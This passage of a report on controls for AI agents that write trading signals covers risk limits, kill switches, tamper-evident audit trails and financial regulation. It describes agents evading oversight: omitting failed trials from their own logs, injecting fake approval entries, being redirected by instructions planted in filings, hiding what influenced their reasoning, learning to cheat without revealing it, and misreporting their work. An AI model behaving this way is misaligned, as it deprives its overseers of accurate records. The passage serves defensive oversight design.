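| Who signs | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | A person designated by senior management authorizes each deployment or substantial update |

The US column follows *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). FINRA (2025), which oversees US brokers, still listed the rule among its oversight topics in December 2025, and ESMA's briefing of February 2026 still relies on the articles of RTS 6 described here. A firm should still check both rules for amendments before relying on a detail.

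A broker's limits mainly protect the broker. A threshold that suits a $1 billion fund could let a pilot with a $1 million limit send $50 million of orders, so the fund needs its own, tighter limits.

Firms bound by RTS 6 can't deploy a trading algorithm on automatic tests alone, because a designated person has to authorize it. A new signal probably needs authorization too, even if the firm sees it as just another input to an algorithm already authorized, because ESMA counts any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior or risk as a material change.

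Having a trader approve each order doesn't exempt a firm from the rules either. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer sets even one parameter of the order, such as its timing or quantity. An agent that only suggests an opportunity falls outside the definition if a person then trades without an algorithm. ESMA's briefing isn't binding, but national regulators may use it in inspections (ESMA, 2026).

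ESMA expects firms to have hard blocks, which traders can't override alone, and recommends soft blocks, which warn them earlier. To stop traders from getting around a hard block by splitting an order, it expects firms to check the original order, each piece and the running total. These checks would also catch a loop like Knight's.

### Signals that fail together

Limits on individual signals don't usefully cap the combined loss if many signals lead to the same bet. The table shows the typical yearly variation of 50 pilots of $1 million each, assuming each varies by 10%.

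| Average correlation between pilots | Typical variation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.7 million |
| 0.2 | $2.3 million |
| 0.5 | $3.6 million |
| 1 | $5.0 million |

Each pilot has the same limits in all four rows, but the combined risk in the last row is seven times that in the first. A rule that rejects a new signal only if its correlation with an existing one exceeds 0.5 could still let the fund reach the combined risk in the third row. The fund therefore needs limits on the whole group, such as a halt to new pilots once the group's combined losses reach $2 million. It can also run all its signals on the same damaged copy of card_spend and count how many would trigger orders to buy the same shares.

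Other firms' signals can also fail at the same time, since agents built on similar models may react alike. Sury gives an example of crowded positions from the summer of 2025, when long-short equity funds lost an estimated 4% in under two months while broad markets rose 8%, but he doesn't show that language models caused the losses. There is more direct evidence in a working paper distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research and described in the Wall Street Journal article, in which models asked to build a general investment strategy recommended concentrated portfolios of expensive stocks that received heavy media coverage. The article also mentions the "quant meltdown" of 2007, when several quantitative funds rushed to sell at once.

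The fund can limit how long its own positions would take to sell, even though it can't see other firms' positions. Suppose it holds $1.4 million of stock in a restaurant chain, and $5 million of that stock trades each day. Selling at 10% of that volume takes about three days. If five funds with the same holding sell at that rate at the same time, they account for half the day's trading and will probably push the price down. A smaller position limit for thinly traded shares reduces this risk, but it also reduces what the fund can earn from a good signal.

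### Stopping the agent and closing its positions

The agent and the signal it wrote are separate programs, so shutting off the agent doesn't stop the signal from trading, and stopping the signal leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought.

| Action | What ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and withdraw its credentials | New queries, code and proposals | Live signals that it wrote |
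| Disable the signal | New scores and orders | Orders already at the exchange, and positions |
| Cancel open orders | Trades that haven't executed | Positions |
| Close the positions | Exposure to further price changes | The loss so far and the cost of closing |

The "kill functionality" in RTS 6 cancels only unexecuted orders. Firms need separate arrangements to manage outstanding positions and to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Knight's loss came from the billions of dollars of unwanted positions it still held when its router stopped.

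Canceling orders can add risk. If the fund uses the restaurant signal to buy shares in 14 chains and then bets against an index of restaurant shares to offset moves in the whole sector, a shut-off between the two steps leaves it holding the shares without the offsetting bet. Selling everything at once may also be a mistake if the shares are thinly traded.

The fund should write a closing plan before a signal goes live, stating when to hold, hedge or sell and how fast. The person on duty would carry it out with a separate program, because a signal running on damaged data may also select the wrong shares to sell. Every order needs a label that identifies the signal that generated it. Knight's staff couldn't quickly trace the positions in their account because it mixed trades from several sources.

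RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their arrangements every year, and any fund would benefit from a rehearsal. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The example fund's plan could have staff disconnect the system first and look for the cause afterwards.

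## Audit trails and legal duties: what is recorded and who answers

An audit trail is a protected record of what the agent did, which data it used and who approved the result. The example fund's staff need this record to find the cause of a bad trade. It also has to be usable by an outsider, such as an auditor who arrives two years later, when the researcher may have left and the fund may have replaced the model.

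US bank examiners have begun to ask for similar records. *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its considerations include records that let a bank reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework doesn't apply to the fund, but a good test of any log is whether someone can use it to reconstruct what the AI did.

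### A sample record

Suppose the reviewer approved the change from four weeks to eight in the restaurant signal, and the fund traded on it the next morning. The record could look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Head of US equity research, October 14, 2026, 09:14: "Do public holidays distort the restaurant signal?" |
| Agent | Account for proposals, harness version, exact model version and settings |
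| Prompts and outputs | Full text sent to the model and returned by it at every step |
| Queries | 14 run and one refused (customers' zip codes), each with its text, the access rules applied and a hash of the rows returned |
| Data version | Lakehouse commit 91f3 |
| Code | Hash 7c1e, with the versions of all software packages |
| Trials | Nine periods tested in 11 runs, two of which crashed, with every result |
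| Test results | Sharpe ratio of 1.24 with eight weeks and 1.20 with four; all five verifier checks passed |
| Review | Reviewer's name, the form as displayed, opened 14:02, decided 15:10, written reason |
| Approval | Signature on release ID 4d19 |
| Orders | October 15: 12 orders, $3 million sold and $3 million bought, each labeled with the signal and release ID |

An outsider can trace one of the orders back from its label to the release ID, and from there to the signature, the code and the data. The trials show how many alternatives the agent tried before it settled on eight weeks. If any of these links is missing, the outsider has to rely on what people remember.

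FINRA suggests that firms store prompt and output logs and track which model version they used and when. Some providers offer a general model name that they later point to a newer model, so if the fund logs only that name, nobody can tell afterwards which model wrote the signal.

Refused queries belong in the audit log even though they return no data. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that activity outside an agent's approved purpose "may be treated as a control failure" even if the result looks reasonable. A log of only successful steps would not show that an agent had tried ten forbidden tables before it found a permitted one.

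The review times serve a similar purpose. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that its human oversight worked. A signature alone can't show that. The reviewer in the sample had the form open for 68 minutes, which doesn't prove careful reading, but an approval after 40 seconds would be good evidence that the reviewer hadn't read it carefully. The fund should also keep the form as the reviewer saw it, because a reviewer can't fairly be blamed for missing a warning that wasn't on the form.

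### Append-only storage and hash chains

The record is useful only if nobody can change it without being detected. Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents anyone from altering or deleting old ones. To correct a mistake, someone adds an entry that refers to the incorrect one.

A hash chain makes changes visible even if someone gets around the storage rules. The logging program calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the hash of the entry before it:

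hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1 + contents of entry n)

Suppose someone edits the second entry to show two trial runs instead of 11.

| Entry | Contents | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| 2 | Trial runs | b81d | 60c7 |
| 3 | Approval | 92e4 | f15a |
| 4 | Orders | 0d76 | 7be9 |

The edit changes every later hash, so an auditor who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 2. But a person who controls the whole log could also replace all the hashes, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. The auditor can detect both if the fund sends it the latest hash every evening. If the auditor holds 0d76, a rewritten chain that ends in 7be9 will not match. Changes to that day's entries can still go unnoticed if they are made before the evening's hash goes out, so a fund that trades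 all day might send hashes every few minutes.

The chain can't show that an entry was never written. To detect the omission, the fund needs a second record from another system, such as the catalog's own list of queries or the broker's own list of orders. If the catalog recorded 16 requests from the agent's credential on October 14 and the audit trail has 15, someone should look for the missing one.

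### Why the agent must not write to its own log

An agent that kept its own log could leave out the failed trials, so the reviewer would see two tests instead of 11. The agent could omit information without intending to deceive. If asked to summarize its work, it might drop the crashed runs as unimportant, or an instruction planted in a filing might cause it to omit the filing's name.

The harness, the catalog, the test program and the merge program should therefore write the entries, each through an account that can only add to the log. The agent's explanation still goes into the record, in a field marked as the agent's own statement. The logging program has to treat that text only as data. Otherwise, the agent could write a line break followed by text that looks like an approval, and a poorly written program might later read it as a separate entry.

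The agent shouldn't be able to read the log either, because the log contains other people's requests and results from prices_holdout. If the logging program stops working, the harness should stop the agent. Otherwise the log will have a gap from a time when the fund's systems were malfunctioning.

### Replaying code and rerunning a model

An auditor may want to confirm that the recorded inputs produce the recorded result. The fund can check this exactly for the data and the code by loading commit 91f3, installing the recorded packages, running the code with hash 7c1e and comparing the scores with those in the log. If the code uses random numbers, the fund also needs a record of the seed, the starting value that determines the sequence. Small differences can still appear when a computer adds many numbers in a different order, so the fund should fix the order or state in advance how large a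 difference it will accept.

Replay also requires the old data to exist. Table formats such as Iceberg let firms delete old snapshots to save storage, and a routine cleanup could remove the rows behind a live signal. The fund should exempt from cleanup every snapshot that an approved release refers to. It should also check its contract with the card-data vendor, because a clause requiring it to delete the data when the contract ends would make later replay impossible.

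Rerunning the language model may not reproduce its original output. The model usually picks each token partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, its output can vary because the provider's computers process many customers' requests together. The provider may also have retired the model. Small differences matter because each step depends on the ones before. If an agent repeats its earlier choice 95% of the time at each of 20 steps, it repeats the whole sequence only about 36% of the time.

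The fund can avoid the problem by storing the model's outputs and feeding them back instead of calling the model again. The replay then shows which queries, code and scores those outputs led to, but not why the model produced the outputs or whether it would produce them again.

If the model is still available, the fund can answer the latter question by giving the agent the same request 20 times and counting how often it proposes eight weeks. If it does so in 18 runs, the proposal is at least stable. If it proposes seven different periods across the runs, the reviewer should treat the choice of eight weeks as close to arbitrary. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports a related concern in the OCC's framework, that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its provider updates the model.

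### Whether logged reasoning explains the decision

Ziang Fang of Man Numeric argued that his firm's agents can be more transparent than human researchers because they log a reason for every decision. The evidence only partly supports his claim.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the question included the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would have mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. In the rest, a log of the model's reasoning would have contained an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

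The same could happen at the example fund. The agent might choose eight weeks because an old research note recommended it, then write a paragraph attributing the choice to public holidays.

METR reached a more favorable conclusion in August 2025 using harder clues. When a model could use a clue only by working through several steps, its written reasoning nearly always showed it doing so. This makes sense because a model can follow a simple nudge without writing anything down but needs the text for a long calculation. Earlier that year, OpenAI researchers also found that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

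These experiments used models that are now old. The 2026 evidence is less direct, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. Some models in Fei and Yang's tests wrote queries that their own reasoning had ruled out, and GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its work. Neither result shows how often a research agent's explanation would be wrong.

The fund should keep the model's reasoning, since it can point to faults that nobody would otherwise look for. Suspicious reasoning is much stronger evidence of a fault than clean reasoning is evidence that there was none. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, and the log should label it as a summary.

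The fund can test an explanation that makes a claim about the world. For example, if holidays distort the four-week comparison, removing the holiday weeks from the data should eliminate most of the eight-week comparison's advantage. If the advantage stays the same, the explanation is wrong, whatever the agent's reasoning looked like. The finished signal is easier to explain than the search that led to it, because it is a fixed formula and the fund can calculate exactly how much each company's card receipts contributed to each trade.

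### The log as a store of sensitive data

A complete log combines data that the fund otherwise keeps separate. It may contain rows from positions, passages from deal_files, and the questions that researchers asked about companies before the fund bought their shares. Anyone who can read the whole log can get around most of the read limits described earlier. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework treats prompts, outputs and logs as new data that a bank may need to govern.

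The fund can split the record into a main log, which holds times, account names, hashes and approvals, and a separate store, which holds the full prompts and query results. The store's contents should have the same permissions as the tables they came from, so that a person who can't read deal_files can't read a prompt that quotes from it. Someone investigating a restaurant trade could then confirm, without seeing the merger papers, that the public-shares agent had no access to them. The fund should log each time someone opens the store, and an auditor's access should cover one case and then expire.

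Even a hash can leak information if the original has few possible values. There are about 42,000 US zip codes, so anyone with the hash of one zip code can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. Adding a long random value to the original before hashing prevents this, as long as that value is kept in the restricted store.

The fund may have to delete some personal data before the rest of the record. If it encrypts each item with a separate key, it can make a customer's data unreadable by destroying the key, and the hash chain stays intact. An auditor can still see that the item existed and when the fund removed it, but nobody can replay a test that depended on it. The fund should get legal advice before it destroys any key, because a record-keeping rule may require it to keep data that a privacy rule requires it to delete.

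### What FINRA observed and what its rules require

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on December 9, 2025, was its first to discuss AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may act without human validation and approval, and may exceed what the user intended or had the authority to permit. It also warned that long chains of reasoning can make results hard to trace and audit. FINRA's members, however, do not include funds that only manage clients' money.

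These are warnings about what could happen. The report doesn't count incidents or estimate how common the problems are. Its suggestions are optional. Firms may wish to consider where to put a "human in the loop" and how to track and restrict agents' actions. The report states that it creates no new legal requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. Debevoise refers to FINRA's "expanded expectations" for monitoring, which makes the text sound more demanding than it is.

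*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post by Ruppert, the FINRA executive who co-leads its work on generative AI, lists trade execution agents among the types of agent that member firms are beginning to explore. These agents analyze markets, generate strategies and execute transactions with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert repeats that FINRA's existing rules still apply.

The binding rule, FINRA Rule 3110, requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. It also requires procedures for a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) to review the firm's transactions and document the review in writing. The review can be risk-based and can take place after a trade, so a person doesn't have to approve each of an agent's outputs. But a broker would have trouble complying if it let an agent trade and made nobody responsible for reviewing the results.

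### The Advisers Act duties in the Two Sigma case

A US firm that manages a $1 billion private fund generally has to register with the SEC under the Investment Advisers Act. The SEC applied three of the Act's duties to Two Sigma after the unauthorized changes to its models, and all three would apply to the example fund's manager.

Under the Act, an adviser is a fiduciary and owes its clients a duty of care. Section 206(2) prohibits practices that operate as a fraud or deceit on clients, and the SEC can prove a violation by showing negligence, without proving intent to deceive. Two Sigma's difficulty was that employees had warned about the open database years before the firm fixed it. An audit trail can therefore also count against a fund. If its log shows 30 refused attempts to reach live_parameters and nobody responded, the fund can hardly argue that it didn't know.

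Rule 206(4)-7 requires an adviser to adopt and implement written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act, review them at least once a year, and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. Because the adviser must implement its policies, the commitments in them carry legal weight even when the law doesn't otherwise require them. No provision of the Act requires a person to approve each signal, but if the fund's policy says that an independent reviewer does so, and reviewers sign without reading, the SEC could treat that as a violation. A fund that wants to run small pilots without individual review should write that into its policy first.

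Section 203(e)(6) of the Advisers Act allows the SEC to sanction an adviser that fails reasonably to supervise someone who breaks the securities laws. The provision refers to "another person" under the adviser's supervision, and the Act defines a person as a human being or a company, which an AI agent is not. The adviser is still responsible, because the duty of care and the duty to have working policies are its own, and it must still supervise the researcher who directs the agent. The section also gives supervisors a defense, which good records make much easier to prove, if they had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation and had no reason to think that people were ignoring them.

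### Which records US law requires

Rule 204-2 requires a registered adviser to keep, among other records, a memorandum of each order that identifies the person at the firm who recommended the transaction and the person who placed the order. This requirement is hard to apply to an automated signal, since perhaps nobody looked at the trade. The rule doesn't specify how to fill in the memorandum when software both wrote the signal and sent the order. The fund's best option is to make a portfolio manager responsible for each live signal and to link the memorandum to the signed release ID.

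The rule also covers working papers that support any performance figures the adviser advertises. If the fund shows investors the restaurant signal's backtest, it must keep the records behind the calculation. It is less clear whether the rule covers every prompt and discarded draft. Its provisions on written communications concern matters such as recommendations and orders, and the SEC wrote them before anyone did research by exchanging text with a program. A cautious fund will keep the full record of any research that led to a live signal.

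An adviser must keep most of these records for five years from the end of the fiscal year in which it made the last entry, with the first two years in its own office. It must also reasonably protect electronic records from loss, alteration and destruction, and limit access to authorized people.

Rule 17a-4 is stricter but applies to broker-dealers. It requires them to keep most records for three or six years. Firms can keep electronic records in storage that nobody can rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they can instead keep a time-stamped audit trail that shows every change and deletion, including who made it, and lets them recreate the original record. Neither rule requires a hash chain, so the example fund would be doing more than the law requires.

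### US guidance for banks

Banks have long had more detailed guidance on models than investment advisers have. For 15 years their standard reference was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that some descriptions of good practice still cite. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17. The OCC issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined them.

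The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still applies to traditional quantitative models. If a bank did the example fund's work, the guidance would not cover the agent that searches for restaurant signals, but it would probably cover the signal itself, a fixed formula that turns card receipts into a forecast. A bank could not avoid the guidance on a trading model by having an agent write it.

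For models within the scope of its guidance, the Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", or critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to bring about changes. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impractical, the bank can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime, much as the example fund does with a $1 million pilot. The Federal Reserve also asks banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data.

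The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of the bank's models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

For several months, US bank regulators asked about agents but had no written guidance specific to them. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorized limits. By October they were asking whether banks could track and audit agents' decisions and whether people remained involved in key ones, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

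The OCC published its framework for examiners on November 4. Following a presidential order, it uses "super intelligence" for what regulators previously called artificial intelligence. Under its main principle, controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A simple agent that can initiate transactions may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

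Morrison Foerster explains that the framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The example fund has a human in the loop at the release gate and a human on the loop once a signal is trading live every morning.

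Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers in the OCC's framework, from tools fully under human control to critical uses with partial or full autonomy, and notes that the OCC assigns no fixed controls to any of them. Mayer Brown cites a passage closer to the fund's situation, which says that a use a bank has approved for internal research may need additional review before it becomes "customer-facing or decision-relevant". The release gate marks the same boundary, although the OCC only suggests the review and its framework creates no new expectations for banks.

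### The EU, the UK and Singapore

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. In finance, these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The list doesn't include systems that choose investments or trade. The fund's research agent would therefore not be high-risk for that work, but it would become high-risk if the lending team used it to score individual borrowers.

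Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them. Even for these systems, the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

The UK has relied mainly on existing financial rules, and the Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a senior manager can be personally accountable if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager responsible for trading would need to show that the controls on an agent were reasonable, and the audit trail would be the main evidence. Separate model-risk principles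 from the Prudential Regulation Authority call for independent validation of models, but they cover banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, not ordinary investment funds.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that would cover all financial institutions and explicitly include AI agents. Under the proposal, firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess the risk of each and apply human oversight in proportion. The consultation closed in January 2026, so a firm there should check for the final text before relying on the draft. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, which the country's media and technology regulator published also in January 2026, is more specific about approval. It recommends that organizations define checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's action, for example before an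 irreversible step.

The strongest requirement for human approval comes from RTS 6, which predates these agents. It requires authorization for each new or substantially updated trading algorithm, even if an agent wrote the code.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Does a person have to approve the agent's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers Act | Binds the example fund's manager | No, unless the firm's own policy promises it |
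| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binds US brokers | No, but a principal must review transactions |
| US bank guidance of April 2026 | Not enforceable, and excludes agents | No, though it recommends validating the resulting model before use |
| OCC framework | Guides examiners | No, though examiners may consider whether high-consequence uses need it |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but its high-risk list omits investing | No |
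| RTS 6 | Binds EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Yes, for each deployment or substantial update |
| UK senior managers regime | Binds regulated firms and their managers | No, but managers must take reasonable steps |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Draft of November 2025 | Not in every case; oversight depends on the risk |
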